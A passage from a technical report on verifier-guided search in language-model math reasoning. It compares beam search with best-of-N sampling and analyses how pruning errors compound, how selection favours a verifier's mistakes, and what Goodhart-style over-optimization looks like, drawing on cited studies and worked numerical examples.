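Problems that the generator solves between 20% and 80% of the time are the most useful. Both prefixes in a pair have the same number of steps, as in beam search. Cinquin and colleagues compared scores with single final answers, which are partly a matter of luck. Comparing scores with success rates avoids this problem. A perfect value model's scores should match the success rates at every depth.

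A success rate estimated from 32 completions has a standard error of up to 0.09. To see how much this noise matters, an evaluator can split the completions into two sets of 16 and check how often both sets put a pair of prefixes in the same order. If the orders match only half the time at some depth, the prefixes there barely differ in their chances of success, and no verifier could gain much by choosing among them. If the orders usually match each other but differ from the verifier's ranking, the error is in the verifier's scores.

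With 100 problems and twelve-step solutions, the completions contain about as much text as 47,000 full solutions, roughly one and a half times as much as a best-of-64 test on MATH-500. But every verifier can score the same prefixes, whereas online searches need new text for each verifier. Adding a verifier requires only 2,400 scores for the prefixes and 800 for the finished solutions.

On the plot, verifier A would stay at 50% until the last point and then jump to 100%. A verifier with a lower last point but better agreement early on might overtake A online, so it would be worth running a full search with both. The plot can't replace the search, because its prefixes come from unguided generation. During a search, the verifier has already chosen the surviving prefixes for their high scores, and it may agree less with the success rates on those.

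## How early selection errors remove correct solutions

A verifier's mistakes do more harm online than offline. Suppose the verifier underrates the correct solution A in the shoe-shop problem. Offline selection can still return D, because D is already finished and its score doesn't depend on A's. But if the verifier underrates the opening "The shoes cost 3 × $40 = $120" during online selection, the search drops that opening and never generates the solutions that would have begun with it.

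### Errors at every step

Offline selection makes one choice per problem, while online selection makes one per step. A prefix is good if the generator still has a reasonable chance of reaching the correct answer from it. If a search that has a good prefix keeps at least one with probability 0.95 at each step, the probability that it still has one after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Chance of keeping a good prefix at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
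|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

To keep a good prefix through 20 steps in 90% of searches, the chance at each step would have to be about 99.5%.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a bound of this form for searches that keep one prefix at a time. Such a search can fail at a step because the generator produces no good continuation or because the verifier scores a bad candidate above all the good ones. If each of N candidates is good with probability p, the first kind of failure has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Joo and Klabjan derive a minimum probability of failure for each step and show that these risks compound over the length of the solution.

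Their own definition of a good prefix is broader and includes any prefix that can still lead to the correct answer. Almost every prefix qualifies, because a generator can always write that it made a mistake and start again. A generator that often does so will solve more problems than the table indicates. The table's figures are also based on equal risk at every step. If the verifier's errors shrink towards the end of a solution, as Joo and Klabjan assume, more of the loss comes from the first few choices.

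### When a wider beam helps

A beam that keeps w prefixes loses all the good ones only if at least w bad candidates outscore every good one. How well this protects good prefixes depends on whether the verifier's errors are independent.

Suppose that each round has one good candidate and twelve bad ones, and that a search that keeps one prefix (b = 1) loses the good one in 5% of rounds. If the bad candidates' scores vary independently, each of them outscores the good candidate with probability 0.43%, and at least two do so in the same round with probability 0.12%. A search that keeps two prefixes therefore still has the good one after 20 steps in 98% of cases, compared with 36% for a search that keeps one.

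Now suppose that all twelve bad candidates misread the coupon in the same way, and that the verifier misses this error in 5% of rounds. In those rounds all twelve outscore the good candidate, so even a search that keeps twelve prefixes discards the good one. Joo and Klabjan's bound for wider beams assumes independent errors, and they acknowledge that a verifier may misjudge similar prefixes in similar ways.

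A wider beam can also lose correct solutions if the number of candidates K stays the same, because each of the b kept prefixes then gets only K/b continuations. Suppose K = 8 and the generator writes a good next step 70% of the time. With b = 1, the kept prefix gets eight continuations, and at least one is good 99.99% of the time. With b = 4, each prefix gets two, and both are bad 9% of the time. If this happens to the only good prefix in the beam, no correct solution remains, even though the verifier made no mistake.

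Cinquin and colleagues found that, with similar numbers of candidates per step, beam search beat greedy search (beam width b = 1) by 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.019).

Generating more candidates may not help. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search that scores a prefix by its estimated probability under the generator, much like the perplexity searches in the previous section. It shows that with b = 1, the search in some cases discards the best solution at least three quarters of the time, however many candidates it samples. If the best solution begins with a less likely token, the search favors a more likely opening, and sampling more candidates doesn't change which opening is more likely.

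They also prove a worst-case bound for wider beams. If the correct token has probability 1/C at every step, the search can lose the correct solution at least half the time unless it draws more than C²/16 samples per prefix. For a token with a 2% chance, that is 156 samples. The correct token would appear about three times among them, but if enough rare tokens are also sampled by chance, they can still push it out of the beam. This worst case needs a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is over six million tokens in this example, so it doesn't describe current language models closely.

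### Search compared with repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang measured how pruning affects coverage. Their generators were two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, fine-tuned on the training problems of GSM8K or MATH. Each verifier started as a copy of its generator. They trained the value model on the final labels of 50 solutions per GSM8K problem or 100 per MATH problem. They trained the process reward model on Math-Shepherd's labels, which are based on counts of correct completions, so it is also close to a value model.

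Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with repeated sampling. The beam search kept b prefixes and generated eight continuations of each, while repeated sampling generated b full solutions. They tested values of b up to 32, ran each setting three times, and reported average coverage.

On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. It was behind with 16 solutions each, and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Search with the value model trailed repeated sampling by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH with 32 solutions. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook it with only four solutions. These figures don't show which verifier guides search better, because the process reward model was used with separate generators, fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd solutions.

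Coverage rose with b under both methods, but more slowly under search. When Yu, Li and Wang held b at 8 and raised K, which gave the verifier more candidates to choose from, the search's coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

The next table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, by MATH difficulty level, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. In the last two columns, neither the generator nor the verifier was trained on problems of the tested level.

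| Verifier, finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

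With 32 solutions, the search's deficit is much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Part of this gap is probably a ceiling effect, since both methods should solve nearly all the easiest problems in 32 attempts. The process reward model's deficits at levels 3 to 5 are well above the nearly 30 points that the paper gives for MATH as a whole.

Unfamiliar problems hurt the value model more than the process reward model. When training left out levels 4 and 5, the value model's deficit grew by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5, while the process reward model's grew by 2.3 and 1.3. Some of the change may come from the generator, because its training left out the same levels.

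### Where the failed searches went wrong

Yu, Li and Wang examined searches guided by the value model, with b = 8 and K = 64, to find out whether the generator or the verifier caused the failures. They completed each candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as good if any completion reached the correct answer. If the generator produced no good prefix at some step, they attributed the failure to generation. If it produced some but the search kept none of them, they attributed the failure to selection.

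| Problems | Generator | Failures due to selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 77.1% |
| MATH level 4, unseen | DeepSeekMath | 84.3% |
| MATH level 5, unseen | DeepSeekMath | 81.2% |

These percentages probably overstate how many failures the verifier causes. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 0.5% chance of success, so no verifier could choose well among them. With 16 completions, each candidate has a 7.7% chance of counting as good. The search keeps only eight candidates and rejects 56, so a lucky completion is much more likely to come from a rejected candidate. The method would record a selection failure in 52% of such rounds.

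Selection failures were most common where good prefixes made up the smallest share of the candidates. A verifier's task is hardest in these cases, but luck also has the largest effect on the labels.

A separate experiment covered only the first selection and raised the number of candidates to 256. With more candidates, more problems had at least one good prefix, but the verifiers' chance of keeping a good one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Random selection would keep that chance constant, so where it fell, the extra candidates had made the verifier's choices worse. Wider beams narrowed the gap to a perfect selector, but the gap was still large at b = 16, the widest beam in this test.

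Yu, Li and Wang then tried two ways of relying less on the value model's scores. The first was to draw the surviving prefixes at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how much the scores matter. At a temperature of 10, the search kept at least one good prefix more often than when it kept the eight highest-scored prefixes. The increase was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the unseen levels.

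This result is striking because a temperature of 10 makes the selection almost random. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, like the model's training labels, a candidate with the highest possible score is only about 11% more likely to survive each draw than one with the lowest. A plausible explanation is that the eight highest-scored prefixes tend to resemble one another, so they are often all wrong together, while random draws are more varied. The measure also favours variety because it depends only on whether at least one good prefix survives, not on how many do or how promising they are.

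The second method, a form of lookahead, completed each candidate once, scored the finished solution with the same value model, and mixed that score with the prefix score. The best mixture gave the prefix score no weight. It gained 1.8 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH, and 6.0 and 2.5 on the unseen levels. Weighting the two scores equally lost 0.8 points on MATH.

Yu, Li and Wang measured both methods only at individual selections. Neither experiment shows how many more problems a complete search would solve.

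### Coverage is not accuracy

Coverage is a suitable measure when a program, such as a proof checker, can recognise every correct solution. In other applications, an imperfect verifier must choose among the finished candidates. Suppose a search ends with 32 versions of one correct solution, while repeated sampling yields 2 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones. Both methods cover the problem, but almost any final selection would succeed after the search, and many would fail after repeated sampling. A method can therefore have lower coverage than another but higher accuracy.

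The search also generated roughly eight times as many steps as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions, because it produced eight continuations of every prefix it kept. At equal amounts of text, one finished solution from the search should be compared with 8 samples, and 32 with 256. That comparison would shrink the search's early lead and widen its later deficit.

Joo and Klabjan report accuracy for a related comparison, in which the same process reward model either guided a search or ranked full solutions. The search kept a quarter of its candidates at each step, and the number of candidates per step equaled the number of full solutions ranked.

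| Generator and problems | Best-of-16 | Beam search, K = 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

In three of the four rows, beam search did better relative to best-of-N at the larger budget, which is the opposite of the coverage pattern. Most of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Other models and verifiers might behave differently, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that best-of-N overtook beam search in accuracy at high budgets. But the large coverage deficits that Yu, Li and Wang found don't imply equally large deficits in accuracy.

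### Small errors over long outputs

The errors discussed so far reject every good prefix. Smaller errors that are harmless individually can also accumulate. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse a search that samples each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's score. If the score is the exact chance of success, the outputs have the same distribution as full solutions sampled from the generator and filtered to keep only the correct ones.

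In their first example, an output is a string of H letters. The generator picks a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and an output is correct if it contains no c. The exact value of a prefix is therefore zero if it contains a c, and otherwise (2/3) to the power of the number of steps left. Now let the verifier make one kind of error. It multiplies the value by 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. If v is the exact value of a new prefix without a c, the search weighs the three letters as follows:

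```
weight of a  = 1/3 · (1 + ε) · v
weight of b  = 1/3 · v
weight of c  = 0

share of a   = (1 + ε) / (2 + ε)
```

With ε = 0.1, the share of a is 52.4%, when it should be 50%. Over H steps the surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of H:

```
expected surplus of a's       = H · ε / (2 · (2 + ε))
standard deviation            = √H / 2
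surplus / standard deviation  = √H · ε / (2 + ε)
```

Over 400 steps, the surplus is 9.5 letters and the standard deviation is 10, so the surplus is about as large as the ordinary variation between outputs. Over 10,000 steps, the surplus is 238 letters and the standard deviation is 50. The surplus is now nearly five standard deviations, and the search's outputs barely overlap with those it should produce.

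Every output is still correct, since none contains a c, but many correct outputs have become practically unreachable. At 10,000 steps, strings with no more a's than b's make up half of all correct outputs, and each is at least 85,000 times less likely than it should be. This is a problem if the output must also meet a condition that the scores leave out. For example, if a later check rejects outputs with more than 51% a's, about 98% of outputs would pass with exact scores, but only 0.3% pass with the 10% error.

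The damage depends on both the size of the errors and whether the scores are consistent with one another. Scores are consistent if the score of every prefix equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't build up with length when the scores are consistent. The scores in the example are inconsistent because a prefix that ends in b has the score v, but its continuations average (1 + ε/2)v. Training a value model to score each prefix separately doesn't ensure consistency.

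The second example uses a score that lags one step behind. Outputs are strings of zeros and ones, the generator picks each digit with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. With exact scores, the search would choose a 1 about 73% of the time. But the verifier gives each prefix the value of that prefix without its last digit. Both options for the next digit then have the same score, so the search picks a 1 only half the time.

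This kind of delay is plausible in real solutions, where a bad choice of variable may become apparent only in the next line. A wider beam can correct the resulting error. Suppose the beam keeps two prefixes and extends each with both digits. The scores don't distinguish between the two continuations of one prefix, but they do show which prefix was better, so the beam keeps both continuations of that one. It then chooses a 1 at every step except possibly the last. Rohatgi and colleagues instead propose VGB, an algorithm that sometimes undoes earlier steps.

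### Exact values can mislead a beam

Beam search can miss the best output even when the verifier makes no errors. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example, shown here with strings of 20 digits, each 0 or 1. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Every string that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512.

The generator picks digits at random, so a string that starts with 0 has a 1/1024 chance of earning the full reward. Its exact value is therefore 1/1024, half the value of a string that starts with 1. Among the first ten digits, only the opening one affects the value. By the tenth digit, 512 possible prefixes start with 1, so even a beam of width 512 fills up with them and discards every prefix that starts with 0. The search ends with a reward of 1/512. Drawing digits in proportion to their scores instead earns an average reward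 of about 1/3. The required beam width doubles with every two digits added to the string.

The beam chooses the wrong opening digit because the values are calculated for a generator that continues without guidance. With guidance, 0 would be the better opening. In the second half, any wrong digit drops a prefix's value to zero, so the search could easily avoid such digits. If the verifier scored each prefix by its best continuation, as Rashid and colleagues propose, a beam of width 1 would find the full reward.

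The example also depends on partial rewards. If outputs are only right or wrong, the value of a prefix is its chance of success, which is an average over its possible next steps, so at least one next step must have a value as high as the prefix. A search that considers every next step and follows the highest exact value will therefore always reach a correct answer, if one is possible. For math problems with a single right answer, the practical dangers are inexact scores and good steps that the generator fails to propose.

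### When pruning pays

Pruning can still be worth its risks, because sampling whole solutions becomes very inefficient when many steps must all be correct. In the example with the letters a, b and c, a 20-letter output is correct with probability (2/3)²⁰, or once in 3,325 attempts, so sampling whole outputs would take about 66,500 letters on average to find a correct one. A search with exact values needs only about 30 letters because it rejects each c as soon as it appears. Even with the 10% error, the search never accepts a c.

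Rohatgi and colleagues express this difference through two coverage coefficients ("coverage" here doesn't mean the share of solved problems). Each is the largest ratio of a probability under the target distribution to the corresponding probability under the generator. The first coefficient compares the probabilities of whole outputs, and the second compares those of single steps. The computation needed for sampling whole outputs grows with the first coefficient. The computation needed for step-level selection with exact values grows with the second, multiplied by the number of steps. Even if the single-step coefficient is only 2, the whole-output coefficient can be as high as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

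Rohatgi et al. prove that, in the worst case, any method that can score only finished outputs needs a number of evaluations proportional to the coefficient for whole outputs, so a better way of choosing among those outputs wouldn't remove this requirement. He et al. find a similar advantage for a version of their beam search that discards rare tokens before ranking prefixes, provided that the best solution is also more probable than the alternatives at every length.

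The length of a solution can therefore determine whether a verifier is better used to choose among finished solutions or to guide generation. Suppose that a generator gets each step right with probability 0.8, and that one wrong step spoils the solution. Suppose also that best-of-16 uses a perfect verifier to choose among finished solutions, while a search with 16 candidates per step stays on a correct path with probability 0.95 at each step.

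| Steps in a solution | One sample | Best-of-16 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 99.98% | 81% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 17% | 36% |

The search discards solutions to the short problems that best-of-16 would have found. It also discards a correct path almost two-thirds of the time on the long problems, but it still does twice as well as best-of-16 there.

The search needs reliable scores on early prefixes, which are hard to learn when success is rare. If one output in 3,325 is correct, a training set of 1,000 full outputs has a 74% chance of containing no correct output. A value model trained on a set with no correct outputs would learn to score every prefix at zero.

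## How selection favours the verifier's mistakes

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good, because the verifier overrates it, or both. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate therefore favours overrated ones. Online selection makes this choice at every step instead of once, and each overrated prefix it keeps becomes the starting point for the next candidates.

### One choice among noisy scores

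Suppose a generator's solutions average 60 points in quality, with a standard deviation of 10. The verifier's score is the true quality plus an error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. The verifier is equally likely to overrate or underrate a random solution. But the highest-scored of 16 solutions has an average score of 85.0 and an average quality of 72.5, so the verifier overrates it by an average of 12.5 points.

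Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when qualities and errors follow bell curves:

```
average overrating of the winner = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

h²  share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality
σ   standard deviation of the scores
κ   expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve
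```

In the example, h² is 0.5, σ is 14.1 and κ is 1.77 for 16 candidates, so the winner is overrated by 12.5 points. If the candidates were all about equally good, h² would be close to zero and nearly all of the winner's lead would be error.

Overrating alone doesn't make selection harmful, since 72.5 is still better than 60. With errors of this kind, adding more candidates keeps helping. The result changes if the verifier badly overrates a rare kind of poor solution. Suppose one solution in 100 has a quality of 20 but contains something that earns it a score of 120.

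| Candidates | Ordinary errors: score, quality of winner | With rare exploits: score, quality of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0, 60.0 | 60.6, 59.6 |
| 4 | 74.6, 67.3 | 76.3, 65.4 |
| 16 | 85.0, 72.5 | 90.2, 64.7 |
| 64 | 93.1, 76.6 | 105.9, 49.7 |

With 64 candidates, the winning score is higher than with fewer candidates, but the winner is a worse solution than one picked at random. A test on 100 random solutions would contain about one exploit, which would hardly affect the verifier's measured accuracy.

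Random errors can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) randomly flipped some verdicts of a program that checks answers to grade-school math problems. Best-of-32 solved 77.2% of the problems with the intact checker, 53.1% with a tenth of the verdicts flipped, and 28.7% with three tenths flipped. With half flipped, it solved 21.1%, no better than without selection.

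Flipping a tenth of the checker's verdicts matters so much because wrong solutions to hard problems far outnumber correct ones. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 solutions include an average of 1.6 correct and 30.4 wrong ones. After the flips, the checker accepts about 1.4 of the correct solutions and 3 of the wrong ones.

### What repeated selection changes

Best-of-16 can make a solution at most 16 times as likely as it is without selection, because it can only return a solution that appears among the 16 samples. A search that picks one of 16 candidates at each step can multiply the probability of every step by up to 16, so after five steps a solution can be over a million times as likely. Online selection can therefore regularly produce text that the generator almost never writes on its own and that is probably missing from the verifier's training and test data.

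For example, suppose a generator writes an empty remark, such as "Let us continue carefully", 2% of the time after a real step and 20% of the time after another empty remark. If a verifier scores empty remarks slightly above real steps and chooses among 16 candidates at each step, it will pick an empty remark whenever there is one. The chance of that is 28% after a real step and 97% after an empty one, so about 91% of the steps in a long solution will be empty. Without guidance, only 2.4% of steps are empty, so an evaluator who tests the verifier on unguided solutions will rarely see this mistake.

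This change in the kind of text the verifier scores is a *distribution shift*. Joo and Klabjan stress that the search itself causes the shift, because it determines which prefixes the verifier scores. Changing the generator has a similar effect even in offline selection, as a 2024 experiment illustrates.

### Early evidence of exploitation

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Charlie Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own generator was a version of PaLM 2. They therefore trained a new verifier on counts of correct completions from their generator, making it what this report calls a value model.

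The comparison mentioned earlier used this verifier, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search outperformed best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones.

Snell and colleagues also divided the problems into five equal groups, according to how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, larger budgets made beam search worse but didn't hurt best-of-N. On the next two, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group. Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so stronger optimization mainly amplifies its remaining errors. This is consistent with the formula for overrating, because when most candidates would succeed, their real differences are small and the verifier's errors determine which one ranks first. On harder problems, beam search also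 finds correct solutions that the generator rarely writes unaided.

Some of the search's outputs were degenerate. In a unit-conversion problem, the search reached the correct answer, 40, with a score of 0.92, and then kept adding lines such as "And we're done!", which scored about 0.9. The correct first step had scored only 0.21. These high scores are reasonable for a value model, because a solution that has reached the right answer is likely to be marked correct. But they do nothing to stop the search from adding more lines. In other cases, the search produced solutions of only one or two steps.

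Lookahead generally did worst at equal budgets. Snell and colleagues see this as further evidence of exploitation, since lookahead optimizes the score most strongly. But with three steps of lookahead, they counted each candidate as four samples, so a budget of 256 samples allowed only 64 candidates. Having fewer candidates may explain part of the result.

### Later tests with larger searches

Later work shows that the decline depends strongly on the verifier. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, ran beam search on MATH-500 with four verifiers and a Llama generator of 8 billion parameters:

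| Verifier | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| PQM | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| CRM | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| PUM | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

PQM learns to rank steps by their value, and CRM estimates the chance that the reasoning has not yet gone wrong. PUM, the paper's own model, learns how much a prefix raises the success rate of several small language models. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 100 almost halved accuracy with the standard model but improved it with the other three. The drop was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator, where the standard model's accuracy peaked at 72.8% with 20 candidates and fell to 69.2% with 100.

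Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, who developed CRM, tested five verifiers in both roles. All five used the same training data and the same base model. These are the results on MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B, the only generator that they used in both tests:

| Verifier | Best-of-8 | Best-of-128 | Beam search, 8 candidates | Beam search, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
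| Outcome reward model | 47.4% | 45.6% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Process reward model | 48.0% | 47.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% |
| PQM | 51.0% | 48.4% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| IPRM | 48.4% | 45.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| CRM | 49.4% | 50.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

IPRM derives step scores from a model trained only on final outcomes. As the number of candidates grew, it lost 4.5 points in beam search and 2.6 points offline, so adding candidates can worsen results in offline selection too. PQM got worse offline but improved slightly online.

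At the larger budgets, IPRM tied with the outcome reward model offline and trailed it by 2.5 points online. With Qwen generators, IPRM was the worst guide by a wide margin. For example, with 100 candidates and a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, it reached 47.5%, against 58.1% for the outcome reward model. In best-of-128 on the same problems, with a different Qwen generator, IPRM led the outcome reward model by 3.8 points. We can't draw a firm conclusion because the generators differed, but an offline test on these problems would not have revealed how poorly IPRM guides a search.

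Dalal and colleagues tried to calculate how many candidates a verifier can handle. They assume one correct candidate with a true advantage of Δ over all the others, and errors with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. The highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates includes a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), simply because it is the highest of many. Setting this bonus equal to Δ gives a limit:

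```
largest useful pool = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )
```

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if it is three times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier can therefore allow a search over many more candidates.

The limit is pessimistic because the model includes only one correct candidate, however large the pool. Sampling more from a generator usually produces more correct candidates. If their share stays the same and all errors follow the same bell curve, a higher top score always means the winner is more likely to be correct, so accuracy would keep rising. The formula explains why large pools contain highly overrated candidates, but accuracy falls only if there is another cause, such as the rare exploits in the first example or a shift in the candidates.

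### Harder search in robot planners

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from robotics. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that choose their movements with a verifier trained on preference labels. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it takes the policy's next 20 actions, creates 256 noisy variants of them, predicts the result of each variant and scores it. It then averages the variants, giving more weight to those with higher scores, executes the first action of the average, and repeats the process. A temperature λ controls how strongly the average favours high scores. At a high temperature, all variants count almost equally, while as the temperature approaches zero, only the top-scored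 variant counts. The main experiments used the true simulator for the predictions, so a learned verifier could introduce errors only through its scores.

The table gives the average true return, which measures how well the robot did. "Gentle" search uses λ = 3, and "hard" search uses λ = 0.01.

| Planner | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
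|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect verifier, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned verifier, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned verifier, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With a learned verifier, harder search lowered the return in all five columns. The worst result, 216, is 76% below the imitation policy's 898, and the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. Yet the verifiers' accuracy on held-out preference labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, and the verifier that produced the worst result had the highest accuracy.

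Not every loss comes from the verifier's mistakes. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, harder search gave worse results even with a perfect verifier, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell after that. On a window-opening task, harder search helped with every number of labels. On the drawer task, it no longer hurt with 2,000 synthetic labels, but on plate-slide it still reduced the return from 977 to 319.

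The human labels were accurate but produced a bad guide because they left out the closest comparisons. One of the two researchers had labelled the 300 pairs without knowing which member of each pair was better, and had marked 55 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. But when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and kept the other 245 in their true order, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among slight variants of one plan, so it needs the close comparisons that the labeller couldn't make.

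The researchers also checked how well each verifier ranked the planner's own variants. The drawer verifier trained on 500 labels judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the variants' true returns. When the researchers kept the total at 500 labels but took half of them from episodes the planner had produced, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This is direct evidence of distribution shift, since only the source of the labels had changed.

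### A bound on the damage

Bakshi and Bose prove how far the apparent gain from a selection can differ from the true gain:

```
| true gain − apparent gain |  ≤  σe · s

s = √( (1/N) · Σ (wi − 1)² )

σe  standard deviation of the verifier's error across the proposals
wi  weight of proposal i, where 1 means no preference
s   distance that the selection moves from the proposals
```

Gains are relative to the average proposal. An error that raises every score equally doesn't matter, because it changes no choices. If a selection spreads its weight equally over the best k of N proposals, the distance s is √(N/k − 1). Suppose that 256 scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the errors have one of 5:

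| Proposals kept | Apparent gain | Distance s | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Best 64 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Best 32 | 16.4 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| Best 1 | 28.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | −51.5 |

The apparent gain is highest when the planner keeps only the top-scoring proposal, but the guarantee is best when it keeps a quarter of the proposals. The last row shows the worst case, where nearly all of the error is in the score of the top-scoring proposal. This worst case gets worse as the number of proposals, N, increases, because the possible error grows with the square root of N while the top score grows much more slowly.

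The theorem also gives a rule for how hard to search. Each proposal gets the weight max(0, (score − c)/λ), where c makes the average weight 1. The planner lowers λ, which increases the distance, until

```
λ · s = σe
```

At that point, moving slightly farther would add as much possible error as apparent gain. If σe is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection can guarantee a gain, and the rule is to avoid searching altogether.

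σe is unknown, but a person can estimate it by picking the better proposal in each of 100 pairs from the planner. If the verifier's ranking matches the person's on a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σe is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. A match on 75 of the 100 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71 and a σe of 0.71 times the spread of the scores. A match on 50 gives a correlation of zero, so the planner doesn't search.

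When these rankings came from the true returns, the planner succeeded in all 50 runs on both the drawer and plate-slide tasks. Its average returns were 840 and 959, compared with 611 and 351 for hard search with the same group of verifiers. With the verifiers trained on human labels, the rule turned search off, and the return stayed at 852. The rule limited search too much on the window task, where harder search would have helped.

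It also can't detect mistakes that the verifier shares with the person who ranks the pairs. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the researcher whose labels had trained the verifier also ranked the 100 pairs, but in all 10 with the other researcher's rankings.

Bakshi and Bose ran a separate best-of-N test, in which the robot repeatedly chose one of N noisy copies of the imitation policy's action. Since each choice affects what happens next, this is online selection with b = 1. Without selection, a single noisy action gave returns of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on plate-slide. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 actions lowered the returns to 530 and 375, and on plate-slide even choosing among 4 lowered the return. With 2,000 pairs, selection did better than a single noisy action for every N they tested.

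All of these experiments used simulated robots and small networks, and most results average 10 or 20 runs, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to language models. The bound still applies to them, because it holds for any selection from a fixed set of candidates. Keeping 4 of 16 prefixes moves a distance of 1.7, compared with 3.9 for best-of-16, so one round of beam search risks less than one offline choice. But beam search repeats its choice many times, and the bound doesn't account for how earlier choices affect later candidates.

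### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong step and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that false positives do more harm, because they steer a search toward flawed reasoning, while false negatives mainly slow the search down.

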